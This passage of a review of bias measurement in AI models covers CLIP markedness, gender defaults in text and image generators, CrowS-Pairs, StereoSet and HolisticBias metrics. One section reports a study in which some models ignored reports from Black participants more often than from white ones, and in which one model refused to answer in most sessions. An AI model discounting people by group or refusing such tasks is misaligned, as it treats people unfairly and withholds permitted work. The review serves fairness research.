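Image-text models allow a more direct test because the picture shows the person's apparent race, so a researcher can check whether the caption the model ranks highest mentions it. The best-known results come from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions and released in 2021. CLIP converts pictures and texts into embeddings in a shared space, where a higher cosine similarity between a picture and a caption indicates a better match.

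Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, used 86,744 photographs of faces that crowdworkers had labelled by race, gender and age. For each photograph, they compared the caption "a photo of a person" with seven captions that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". They counted the photograph as unmarked for race if the plain caption beat all seven. For a group *G* with *n* photographs, the unmarked share is

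*U*(*G*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[cos(*i*, *t*₀) > maxₐ cos(*i*, *t*ₐ)].

Here *i* is the embedding of a photograph in *G*, *t*₀ is the embedding of the plain caption, and *t*ₐ is the embedding of the caption that names attribute *a*. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality is true and 0 otherwise.

Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP ranked the caption "a photo of a person" above captions naming a race or ethnicity for 47.9% of White people, less than 17% of Middle Eastern people, and at most 5.0% of people in each of the Black, Latino or Hispanic, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian groups. It ranked the plain caption above those naming a gender for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. It ranked the plain caption above those naming an age range for more than half of people in their thirties, 6.7% of those over 70, and under 1% of children younger than ten.

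Even White people and men, the race and gender groups for which the plain caption scored best most often, usually got a label. A race caption scored best for just over half of the White people, and a gender caption for nearly three quarters of the men. The plain caption's shares for race and gender are not comparable, because it was tested against seven race captions but only two gender captions, and adding another caption could lower its share but not raise it.

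The captions have another problem, which also affects group-swap prompts. "White" also describes walls, shirts and backgrounds, so "a photo of a White person" may fit White faces poorly for reasons unrelated to whiteness going unmentioned. Wolfe and Caliskan report a second measure that doesn't use captions, the average cosine similarity between pairs of photographs from the same group. It was lowest for White people, at 0.573, and highest for Indian people, at 0.626. They take this to mean that CLIP's embeddings encode race less strongly for White people. The result fits that reading, but it would also occur if the photographs of White people varied more in hair colour, setting or pose.

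Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, reduced that last difficulty by using 18,000 synthetic faces. An image generator produced Asian, Black and White versions of the same invented person, as a man and as a woman, then varied age, smile, lighting and pose separately. Several bias measures, including Wolfe and Caliskan's, gave similar results on these faces and on real photographs.

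Hausladen and colleagues also found that, across the six groups, Asian women's faces fitted "a photo of a person" best and Black men's faces fitted it worst. This is hard to reconcile with a White man as CLIP's default human, but it doesn't contradict Wolfe and Caliskan's result, because they compared captions for the same face, while Hausladen and colleagues compared faces under the same caption. An Asian woman's face can fit "a photo of a person" better than a White man's face does, and fit "a photo of an Asian person" better still. A tester needs the comparison between captions to find out whose race the model leaves out, and the comparison between faces when scoring different faces against the same plain caption. Because faces differ in how well they fit the plain caption, Hausladen and colleagues subtract its score from their other results.

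### Inferences from "a person"

A default can also lead a model to a conclusion that the text doesn't support. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. "A person prepared a meal" doesn't settle whether the cook was a man or a woman, so the right answer is "neither" whether the second sentence is "He prepared a meal" or "She prepared a meal".

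Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, gave this pair to a small model built on word embeddings. The model put the probability of entailment at 0.929 for "he" and 0.238 for "she". The averages over 1,968 such sentences were similar, at 0.884 and 0.314.

The averages are much lower for nouns. When the second sentence began with a word such as "a man" or "a guy", the probability of entailment was 0.197, and for words such as "a woman" or "a lady" it was 0.040. The male default remains, but the gap is 0.16, compared with 0.57 for pronouns. A likely reason is that a pronoun can refer back to the person in the first sentence, which would make entailment more plausible for both "he" and "she". The generic use of "he" would then widen the gap. With the same model and premises, measuring the default with pronouns alone gives a gap more than three times as large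 as measuring it with nouns.

The default also applied to words that don't state a gender. The model was more likely to infer that "a person" was in a stereotypically male occupation, such as engineer, than in a stereotypically female one, such as nurse (0.335 against 0.171). When Dawkins randomly divided the occupations into two groups 10,000 times, almost none of the divisions produced as large a difference.

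Removing the male default can nearly close the gap between "he" and "she" and still leave the model wrong, so a tester shouldn't look only at the gap. Dawkins tried eight published methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. One of them brought the entailment probabilities for "he" and "she" to 0.871 and 0.867, but both answers are wrong. The model had stopped inferring that a person was male and had started treating "person", "he" and "she" as much the same thing.

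Dawkins's model had only about 10,000 parameters, so it is a poor guide to how a current assistant would answer. But it shows that a default in how people use words can carry over into a model's judgments even when the task has a clear correct answer.

### Women by default

More recent text models often reverse the male default. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B write personas and biographies for 63 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender. A typical prompt was to describe a doctor as if writing a biography. They generated 100 texts for each prompt and occupation, then used pronouns and titles such as "Ms." to classify each text as being about a woman, a man or a non-binary person.

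On average, the models wrote about women more often than men. In most occupations, including many in which most American workers are men, the share of women was higher than in US employment statistics. The tendency was stronger in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 than in the older GPT-3.5. Non-binary people almost never appeared. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced none in any occupation, and GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the 63.

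Research on models from before 2024 mostly found stereotypes, with men in male-dominated jobs and women in female-dominated ones. Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers have since tried to increase the representation of women, but they can't confirm it because the companies haven't disclosed enough about training. If they are right, the correction went in only one direction, since the models also wrote about more women in jobs that women already dominate.

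The models wrote about women more often than men, but the wording of the biographies suggests that "woman" is not their unmarked gender. Mickel and colleagues looked for groups of related words that were much more common in texts about one gender, across all three models and several occupations. One group, which included "woman" and "female", was more common in texts about women, and no corresponding group for men met their criteria. So the models mentioned gender more often when writing about women. A tester can't tell which explicit prompt is the unusual one just by counting who appears. "A male engineer" could name the less frequent gender in a model's output while "a female engineer" remains the more familiar phrase.

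Image generators disagree with one another even more sharply. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, compared two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. Each system drew 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable. Software then estimated the gender, race and age of the main person in each picture. The share of men was:

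| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, 93.7% of the people Gemini generated were women, and 70.6% of those GPT generated were men. Replacing "a human being" with "someone" in the prompt changed GPT's output from almost all men to mostly women, a larger shift than many bias tests find when they change the group. Balestri suggests that Gemini's result may come from an attempt to correct an older male bias and GPT's from staying closer to raw web data, but this is a guess because both systems' training is private.

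Both systems produced mostly White people. The software classified 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as White. It identified no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black people and 6 Asian people in GPT's. There is some reason to be careful with Gemini's estimates, because its pictures for "a person" had darker skin than GPT's, averaging 5.1 against 3.5 on a ten-point scale where higher numbers are darker. Balestri attributes some of the difference to makeup, which is common in the pictures of women. The classifier may also have labeled some people of ambiguous appearance as White. Even a fairly large error would leave a strong White default in both systems.

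The average estimated age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and few children or old people appeared. Age gets much less attention than race or gender in swap tests, but a tester who compares "an elderly person" with "a person" is comparing old people with people of about thirty rather than with adults in general.

### From a default to a distorted test

A strong default doesn't by itself make a group-swap test misleading. Both image generators draw White people almost every time when the prompt doesn't mention race, but this isn't evidence of how either would draw "a White doctor" and "a Black doctor", because both of those prompts override the default. The default could still matter if naming the expected group made the phrase odd enough to change the picture, but Balestri used only prompts that named no group, so the study didn't test this.

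The risk is more direct when one side of the comparison is a prompt that names no group. Suppose a tester asks Gemini for pictures of "a person" and "a woman" and measures how often each is smiling. Since 99% of the people in the "a person" pictures were women, the tester would be comparing women with women and would probably find no difference, even if Gemini draws men with much sterner faces. In GPT Image 1.5, the tester would be comparing women with men if the prompt were "a human being", and with a mixture of men and women if it were "someone".

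The tester can avoid this mistake by counting the people in the pictures, although the count may not hold for another system, prompt or task. The count also doesn't measure the size of a marking effect. If a model depicts engineers as women by default, "a male engineer" may be an unexpected prompt. To find out whether that changes the score, the tester would need to vary how expected a phrase is while keeping the group the same.

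## Sentence-probability tests and the frequency of group words

In a sentence-probability test, the score is directly determined by how expected a phrase is. The tester gives a language model two sentences that differ in the group term, such as "The Asian student was good at math" and "The White student was good at math", and compares the probabilities the model assigns them. If the model usually gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, the tester concludes that the model has learned the stereotype. But a rare or odd group term can change the result regardless of what the model has learned about students.

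Researchers work with logarithms because a sentence's probability is the product of many small numbers. The negative logarithm of a probability is called surprisal, and rarer wording has higher surprisal. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means half the probability. If *M* stands for the group term and *U* for the words the two sentences share, the log-probability of a sentence *S* has two parts:

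log P(*S*) = log P(*M*) + log P(*U* | *M*).

The first part depends on how common the group term is, and the second on how well the rest of the sentence fits it. A stereotype about math should appear in the second part. The following log-probabilities are invented:

| Case | Group term in the sentence | Group term | Shared words | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stereotype | Asian | −12 | −20 | −32 |
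| | White | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Stereotype | Asian | −12 | −19 | −31 |
| | White | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| No stereotype, but "White" is odd here | Asian | −12 | −20 | −32 |
| | White | −10 | −21 | −31 |

In the first case the model has no stereotype, but the sentence about the White student is still four times as probable because "White" is four times as common as "Asian". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez found a similar ratio before the word "woman" in news text. In the second case the model gives "good at math" twice the probability for an Asian student, but the whole-sentence score still favours "White", which hides the stereotype.

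The error can also exaggerate a stereotype. In the same news counts, "Black" appears before "woman" more than three times as often as "White" does. In a model with those frequencies, this difference would add about 1.7 bits to the score of any sentence about a Black woman, relative to the same sentence about a White woman, whatever its other words.

### Scoring only the shared words

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this confound in *CrowS-Pairs* by leaving the group term out of the score. Their benchmark has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias. American crowdworkers wrote a sentence about a historically disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed as little as possible to make it about an advantaged group. For example, one sentence says that an important discovery is not what you would expect from "a female astrophysicist", and its copy says "a male astrophysicist"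 instead.

Nangia and colleagues tested masked language models, which predict a missing word from the words on both sides. They hid one shared word at a time, left the group term visible, and added up the log-probabilities the model gave to the hidden words:

score(*S*) = Σᵢ log P(*u*ᵢ | *U* without *u*ᵢ, *M*).

Here *u*ᵢ is the *i*th shared word. The sum approximates log P(*U* | *M*), the second part of the sentence's log-probability. The benchmark's result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and a model without the stereotypes should get 50%. BERT got 60.5%, RoBERTa 64.1% and ALBERT 67.0%.

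This works less well for models that predict text from left to right. If the group term comes first, the tester can add up the log-probabilities of the words after it. If it comes later, the earlier words get the same probability whichever group follows, and computing P(*U* | *M*) exactly would require summing over all the other ways the sentence could have been worded. Nangia and colleagues knew of no tractable way to estimate it reliably. If the tester uses the whole-sentence probability instead, the score again depends on how frequent the group term is.

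*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a similar benchmark covering gender, profession, race and religion, keeps the group the same and changes what the sentence says about it. Part of the test is a fill-in-the-blank task with a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical one, and an unrelated one to check that the model prefers sentences that make sense (Öztürk et al., 2023, *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*). For example, a blank after "My mother is very" could be filled with "overbearing" or "accomplished".

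StereoSet scores the probability of the changed words given the shared ones, P(*M* | *U*). Nangia and colleagues object that a word can score higher on this measure just because it is common. StereoSet changes descriptions such as "overbearing" and keeps the group term the same, so the group term's frequency cancels but the description's still affects the score. If a group swap were scored the same way, "John" could score higher than "Shaniqua" in almost any sentence because it is a more common name.

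Both benchmarks are still in use. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them together, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) builds on StereoSet.

### Dividing by the term's prior probability

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, had already proposed another correction. They score the group term but compare its probability with what the model would give it anyway. To test whether BERT associates programming with men, they

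1. take the probability of "he" in the blank of "___ is a programmer";
2. hide "programmer" as well, and take the probability of "he" in the first blank of "___ is a ___", which is its prior probability;
3. divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm;
4. do the same for "she" and subtract.

Suppose BERT gave "he" a probability of 0.50 and "she" 0.10 in the first sentence, which would seem to show a strong preference for "he". If the priors were 0.40 and 0.08, though, the ratio of probability to prior would be 1.25 for both words and the bias score would be zero, because "he" would also be five times as likely as "she" when the sentence said nothing about programming.

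The two corrections look different, but in principle they measure the same thing. Write *t* for the group term and *a* for the attribute, here "programmer". By Bayes' rule,

log [P(*t* | *a*) / P(*t*)] = log [P(*a* | *t*) / P(*a*)].

When the tester subtracts the value for "she" from the value for "he", P(*a*) cancels. The difference measures how much more probable "programmer" is after "he is a" than after "she is a", so it scores the shared word given the group term. In practice the two methods can disagree, because BERT's predictions for different blanks may be inconsistent.

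Kurita and colleagues found significant associations in all five of their categories, including men with careers and women with family. An older method, based on the similarity of word embeddings, found none of them in BERT. But after the correction, 80.0% of a list of positive traits and 78.9% of a list of negative traits were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she". Such a general lean towards men is hard to read as stereotypes about particular traits. It may instead reflect a male default in descriptions of people, or a prior sentence that is a poor match for sentences about character.

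A corrected score can also be accurate without indicating bias. *Hurtful Words* (2020) used the method on models of clinical text and cautioned that a significant difference need not be an unintended bias, because many medical conditions aren't equally common in men and women. The study therefore compared the scores with published disease rates and the sex ratio in the hospital records.

### What the corrections leave in

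Both corrections remove the group term's own probability from the score, but not its effect on the words around it. In the last case in the table of invented numbers, the model has no stereotype about math. "White" is unusual in a sentence with no racial theme, so the model assigns more probability to other continuations and scores the shared words one bit lower. A tester who scores only the shared words sees the same one-bit advantage for "Asian" as in the second case, where the stereotype was real.

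Some of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs carry this risk. "A male astrophysicist" states a gender that writers usually leave out, and the score for "astrophysicist" depends on whether the word before it is "male" or "female". Other pairs are odd for reasons unrelated to markedness. One crowdworker changed "People from the Middle East" to "People from the Canada". Because "the" appears in both sentences, it counts toward the score, and any competent model will give it a low probability before "Canada". In another pair, a sentence about "African American voodoo women" becomes one about "White American voodoo women".

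Nangia and colleagues recognized that a model might have learned little about a very rare group term. They argued that these models build words from pieces, so an unusual spelling such as "Laquisha" resembles "Lakeisha" closely enough to carry the same associations. This helps with rare names, but not with "White" and "straight", which are common words that writers seldom use to describe people.

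One of their results suggests that something besides stereotypes affects the scores. In 218 of the pairs, the sentence about the disadvantaged group violates a stereotype, so the sentence about the advantaged group is the more stereotyped one. RoBERTa scored the more stereotyped sentence higher in 51.4% of these pairs, compared with 66.3% of the others. A general tendency to score sentences about disadvantaged groups higher, regardless of content, would lower the first figure and raise the second. If that tendency and the effect of stereotypes simply add up, stereotypes add about 9 percentage points to a baseline of 50 in both sets, while the general tendency subtracts about 7 in the first set and adds about 7 in the second.

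This calculation is rough because the two sets contain different sentences, and the stereotypes in one may be weaker. For BERT and ALBERT, the general preference is only about 2 points, which could be chance with 218 pairs. Still, the crowdworkers' method would produce such a preference, since they chose wording to suit the disadvantaged group and then reused it for the other group.

### Reviews of the sentence pairs

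Nangia and colleagues asked five people to judge each of 100 examples from both benchmarks. The majority accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet examples. The researchers also found 23 pairs in their own data that don't isolate a stereotype, such as "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters", where the second sentence changes the group and drops the "not". In another pair, a rider named DeShawn or Hunter clutches the reins after seeing members of the Ku Klux Klan. A Black rider has more reason to be alarmed, so it isn't clear that a fair model should treat the two sentences alike.

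*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) is a broader expert review of StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, and two benchmarks that test how models match pronouns to occupations, WinoBias and Winogender. The problems it lists include statements that are merely true, supposed stereotypes with no clear connection to a group's social position, comparisons between groups that aren't counterparts, sentences that differ in more than one way, and unnatural wording.

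The review also discusses markedness, using "young gay man" and "young straight man" as an example. The second phrase sounds less natural, and a model might assign the first a higher probability for that reason alone. The review gives grounds for doubting the pairs, but it didn't measure how much this or any of the other problems changed a model's score.

Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, raise the same concern about any metric that swaps identity terms. They advise testers to choose comparisons that reflect actual differences in power and to distinguish edits that change the group from edits that negate the claim.

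Some general accounts of the method omit these warnings. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that minimal pairs isolate the effect of identity, so that researchers can detect bias accurately. But one of their examples compares "a Black woman" who loves a song with "a White man" who loves it, which changes both race and gender.

### Keeping only the likely swaps

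Another approach is to discard unlikely swaps before using them. Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) did this for English, using sentence likelihood, in *Improving counterfactual generation for fair hate speech detection*. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to Dutch in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*. They took 2,649 online comments that contained a word for a social group and replaced that word with each of the others on a list of 85. They then scored every sentence with a version of the language model GPT-2 and kept a swap only if its log-likelihood was at least as high as the original comment's.

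This left 49,104 swaps, about 18 or 19 per comment. If every comment had one group word and 84 possible replacements, roughly 22% of the swaps passed.

There is a good argument for the filter. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a comment that all Moroccans should go back to their country. They expect "Turks" to be a more likely replacement than "Germans", because Dutch speakers often direct such remarks at Turks and rarely at Germans. A sentence about Germans would be strange, and a classifier that treats it differently may be responding to the strangeness.

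But the filter can remove the majority terms a tester most wants to compare. Bauer and colleagues introduce fairness with the sentences "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers", which they say a fair classifier should rate as equally hateful. They also say "some people are gay" and "some people are straight" should get similar scores. If writers seldom complain about the Dutch in general or remark that somebody is straight, the second sentence of each pair may be less likely than the first, in which case the filter will drop it. The remaining swaps will then mostly compare one minority with another.

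The filter also uses the probability of the whole sentence, so it doesn't distinguish a poor fit from a rare word. Whether a replacement passes depends partly on the word it replaces, since a common term can pass in place of a rare one even where it makes little sense. Bauer and colleagues found bad swaps among those that passed. "Coming out as female" became "coming out as young", and some sentences had the wrong adjective ending.

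They used the filtered swaps to train a hate-speech classifier, then measured its fairness on a separate set of 34 short templates, each filled in turn with all 85 group words. Training on these swaps reduced the average difference in the classifier's output between groups from 0.24 to 0.10, but increased it from 0.11 to 0.20 for the hateful templates. Because the filter affected only the training data, neither result measures how much filtering would change the gap in a group-swap test.

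### When the model states the probability

A group word can also affect the probability a model states in its answer. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) claim in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* that models often discard information from people whose description mentions a protected group, and that ordinary bias audits miss this.

The models played a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model saw a chip from one urn and judged which urn it came from. Another participant then reported the colour of a second chip from the same urn, and the model stated how reliable it thought that person was. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model wasn't told this. Only the description of the participant changed, for example from "another participant" to "a Black participant", "a white elementary school girl",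 or a participant "who is left-handed". There were 22 descriptions and ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 sessions for each combination, or 6,600 in all.

The correct probability in this game can be calculated exactly. Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, 70% of those in the blue urn are blue, and each urn is equally likely at the start. Drawing a red chip raises the probability of the red urn to 70%. If someone who is right 80% of the time then reports a second red chip, the probability rises to 79%. If the model assumes that person is right only 50% of the time, the probability stays at 70%.

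Arnold and colleagues count an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the person. They argue that it is a separate decision, not just strong distrust, because almost no answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6. If a model declines in a share π of sessions and gives an average reliability of *d* in the others, the overall average is

*d* − π(*d* − ½).

The results for Black and white participants, with the models at their high reasoning setting except for Haiku, which ran at its default, were:

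| Model | Declined (Black / white) | Reliability when assessed (Black / white) | Overall gap, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% / 33% | 1.00 / 1.00 | +0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

A tester who dropped Luna's answers of 0.5 as non-answers would find that Luna rated Black participants as slightly more reliable, although it ignored them five times as often. The overall average can also fail to show the difference. Luna gave no assessment of a Black male professor in 27% of sessions and of a white male professor in 10%, but the average reliability rating was 0.77 for both.

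The main result depends heavily on Luna. Terra declined white participants slightly more often, Opus never declined anyone, and the differences for Sonnet were not significant. Haiku declined "a Black participant" more often than "a white participant" (90% against 70%), but the difference disappeared when the description also gave gender and status. A tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, refused before producing an answer in 66% of sessions with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one.

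Arnold and colleagues predicted from markedness that any description would make models decline more often, and they report that describing someone as left-handed, tall or late did so. This is a marking effect, since none of these traits bears on honesty. It doesn't explain Luna's racial gap, however, because if unusual wording were the cause, "a white participant" should have led to at least as many refusals as "a Black participant". Arnold and colleagues attribute the gap to training that discourages models from using protected attributes. That is plausible, but they didn't test the same models before such training.

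The choice of word also matters. When Luna declined a "Black" participant, its explanation mentioned identity 65% of the time. In Spanish, the rate was 70% for *afrodescendiente* and 0% for *negro*, the usual translation of "Black". These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the answers, because models gave the same justification for reliabilities from 0.5 to 1.0.

Whether an answer of 0.5 is a mistake is also debatable. The model has no details of the participant's record, and the participant adds, "I'm not sure how much that tells us, though." The original prompt also defined 0.5 as "no information". When Arnold and colleagues removed that definition, declines became rarer but the racial difference remained, at 27% against 3%. Caution could justify answering 0.5 for everyone, but not answering it more often for Black participants.

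Telling the models to treat the description as irrelevant didn't restore the information. They then declined between 63% and 93% of the participants in every group, including those with no description. Feedback worked better. When the models played twelve rounds, received an accuracy score and learned after each round whether the report was true, the racial gap fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations.

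## Descriptor lists such as HolisticBias

Handwritten sentence pairs cover only the comparisons their writers thought of. A descriptor list covers far more, because a program can insert every term into every template. Smith, Hall and colleagues at Meta introduced one of the largest lists, HolisticBias, in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022). It has 594 American English descriptors in 13 categories, called axes: ability, age, body type, culture, gender and sex, nationality, political ideology, race and ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, nonsense words, and a mixed axis called "characteristics" that includes jobs, marriage, addictions and military service.

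A program combines each descriptor with 30 nouns for people, such as "grandmother", "guy" and "veteran", and puts the resulting phrases into 26 conversational templates. One template produces "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother." Others ask for an opinion ("What do you think about disabled parents?") or express one ("I love disabled parents").

The list has 459,758 sentences. Combining all 594 descriptors with all 30 nouns and 26 templates would give 463,320, which is 3,562 more. Seven descriptors, including "Latina", "Latino" and "lesbian", go only with nouns of the matching gender, and that restriction accounts for the exact difference. Every other combination must therefore be on the list, including "an unmarried wife", "a pregnant grandpa" and "a retired kid".

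The total also doesn't include the 780 possible sentences without a descriptor, such as "I'm a parent." A tester who uses the list as published can compare "a disabled parent" with "a non-disabled parent", but not with "a parent".

### Choosing the terms

Smith and colleagues began with a list of terms they came up with themselves. They added words with similar embeddings, and synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Then they invited people from the groups concerned to comment on the list and suggest terms. More than two dozen took part, including specialists in racial justice and in the language of disability.

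The published list marks terms that these reviewers considered dispreferred, such as "wheelchair-bound", or polarizing, such as "Latinx". Smith and colleagues kept outdated words such as "handicapped" because users may type them and because they occur in training data. They left out slurs, which a blocklist can catch. They caution that experts disagree about some terms, and that a word can be offensive from an outsider but preferred within the group. Their bias measures ignore the "dispreferred" and "polarizing" labels, so a model that responds differently to "handicapped" and "disabled" gets a higher bias score, although both words refer to the same people and the difference may reflect only the words' connotations.

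The eight nonsense words, called nonce terms, are "blicket", "stad", "mell", "coodle", "doff", "tannin", "fitch" and "tulver". They come from research on how young children learn words and are meant to sound like English but have no meaning. Smith and colleagues included them to see how models respond to unfamiliar descriptors. But at least two are ordinary English words. To doff a hat is to take it off, and tannin makes red wine taste dry.

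### Comparing likelihoods

Likelihood Bias, one of the two main measures, compares the perplexity, or improbability, of sentences with different descriptors. For a given template, each descriptor has a set of sentences that differ in the noun and in small details such as hyphens. The Mann–Whitney U test ranks the sentences for two descriptors by perplexity and checks whether one descriptor's sentences tend to rank higher. Likelihood Bias is the share of descriptor pairs on an axis for which the test finds a significant difference:

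LB = [2 / (*D*(*D* − 1))] Σ *r*ᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs *i* < *j*.

Here *D* is the number of descriptors on the axis, and *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the test finds a difference between descriptors *i* and *j*, and 0 otherwise.

Smith and colleagues reported this measure for the template "I love [plural noun phrase]" on two now outdated models. In GPT-2 (774 million parameters), it ranged from 38% for nationality to 78% for characteristics. In BlenderBot 2.0, a Meta chatbot (2.7 billion parameters), it ranged from 54% for nationality to 82% for sexual orientation.

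A high score doesn't indicate which group a model favours, or by how much. With enough sentences, the test can detect even a tiny difference. The measure also depends on how common each descriptor is, because it scores the whole sentence, including the descriptor.

For example, in GPT-2's results for ability, "able-bodied" had one of the lowest perplexities and "non-disabled" one of the highest among descriptors with the same number of tokens. Both describe people without disabilities. If the test found a difference between them, as seems likely, the pair raised the model's bias score for ability. "Able-bodied" is the older and more familiar word, while "non-disabled" is more common among people who discuss disability. The reviewers marked "able-bodied" as dispreferred but not "non-disabled".

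"Cisgender" poses a similar problem. Writers who use it are usually discussing gender identity, while most cisgender people appear in text as men and women. "I love cisgender dads" is therefore a poor substitute for an ordinary sentence about dads. Some defaults have no term on the list. The body-type axis, for example, has about twenty words for heavy people, from "plump" to "morbidly obese", and several for thin people, but none for people of average weight.

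Odd pairs of descriptors and nouns also affect perplexity. "Unmarried" contradicts "wife", "husband" and "spouse", and sounds strange before "kid" and "child", while "tall" goes with all of these nouns. A comparison between two descriptors therefore depends partly on how many of the 30 nouns each one suits.

### Seventeen words for sexual orientation

The sexual-orientation axis is short enough to work through:

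| Group | Descriptors on the list |
|---|---|
| Asexual or aromantic | asexual, ace, aromantic |
| Bisexual | bi, bisexual |
| Demisexual | demisexual |
| Gay | gay, homosexual |
| Lesbian | lesbian |
| Pansexual | pan, pansexual |
| Polyamorous | polyamorous, poly |
| Queer | queer |
| Straight | straight, hetero, heterosexual |

The entries include everyday words ("gay"), clinical ones ("homosexual") and informal short forms ("ace", "poly"). Some, such as "pan" (cookware) and "ace" (a playing card), also have unrelated meanings.

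Seventeen descriptors make 136 pairs. Only 42 of them compare a word for straight people with a word for another group. Eight pairs, such as "bi" and "bisexual", compare two words for the same group. The remaining 86 compare one minority with another. Suppose the test responds perfectly to one distinction and finds no other differences:

| The model distinguishes only | Significant pairs | Likelihood Bias |
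|---|---|---|
| words for straight people from all others | 42 | 31% |
| short forms (ace, bi, pan, poly, hetero) from all others | 60 | 44% |
| "lesbian" from all others | 16 | 12% |

A model that responds only to the length or informality of the word gets a higher score than one that treats straight people differently from everyone else. If all 17 words entered the calculation, BlenderBot's 82% corresponds to at least 111 of the 136 pairs, so at least 69 of the significant differences must be between two minority terms or two words for the same group. Some of these may reflect real differences in how the model treats minorities, but the score can't separate them from effects of wording.

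In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) found signs of such a split in a different task. They used an expanded version of the list to write prompts such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as", which five families of models then continued. A classifier rated the regard, or respect, that each continuation showed for its subject. "Ace", "pan" and "poly" tended to get fewer negative continuations than longer words ending in "-sexual". Esiobu and colleagues note that some of the short forms have other meanings, so a model may sometimes have processed the word in a sense unrelated to sexuality.

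### Differences in the replies

A chatbot's replies matter more than the probability it assigns to the user's sentence, so Smith and colleagues generated at least 240,000 replies to their sentences from each of several models. A classifier gave every reply a probability for each of 217 styles, such as "Sympathetic", "Curious" and "Envious". Before classification, they replaced any mention of the descriptor in the reply with "left-handed" so that the group term itself wouldn't affect the probabilities.

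They call the resulting measure Full Gen Bias. It is calculated as

FGB = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σₛ Var( *p̄*ₜₛ(*d*) ),

where *T* is the number of templates and *p̄*ₜₛ(*d*) is the average probability of style *s* among the replies to descriptor *d* in template *t*. For each template and style, a tester finds how much this average varies from one descriptor to another. The tester then adds up the variances for all styles and averages the sums over the templates. Partial Gen Bias does the same for a few related styles, which shows how much sympathy or confusion, for instance, contributes to the total.

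Smith and colleagues multiplied the results by 1,000 for readability. DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter model trained on Reddit conversations, scored 3.04. The smaller BlenderBot 2.0 scored 7.46 and the larger one 8.89. Three sympathetic styles accounted for 2.77 of the larger model's score.

When a user introduced herself as a woman who is hard of hearing, the larger BlenderBot replied that it was sorry to hear that and assured her she could still enjoy hiking. The paper takes its title from such replies. The phrase "I'm sorry to hear" appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies to 20 disability descriptors. Smith and colleagues chose the 20 with the most distinctive replies, so the rate for the whole disability axis was probably lower. For 20 descriptors of gender, religion and sexual orientation that tended to cause confusion, the phrase appeared in only 4.5% of replies, but 9.6% contained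 the words "what is a", either to ask about the term or in some other use.

Full Gen Bias counts all differences in style, whether or not they are appropriate, so condolences to a widow count as bias just as condolences to a woman who is hard of hearing do. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptors may deserve a sympathetic reply. When they trained the larger BlenderBot to reduce the measure, its score fell by 24%, and "widowed" was among the descriptors whose replies lost the most sympathy. The model also repeated users' sentences more often. The share of "I hate" sentences about deaf people that it repeated word for word rose from 25% to 100%.

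The number of terms for each group affects the score too. Suppose that a share *k* of the descriptors on an axis refer to the majority, and that the model uses a sympathetic style with probability *a* for them and *b* for everyone else. The variance for that style is

*k*(1 − *k*)(*a* − *b*)².

On a balanced axis, *k*(1 − *k*) is 0.25. The ability axis has more than 60 descriptors, but only four name people without the conditions it covers ("able-bodied", "nondisabled", "non-disabled" and "neurotypical"), so the factor is about 0.06. The same difference in treatment would therefore contribute about four times as much on a balanced axis. Adding more synonyms for "disabled" would shrink the factor further without any change in the model.

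### Nonsense words as a control

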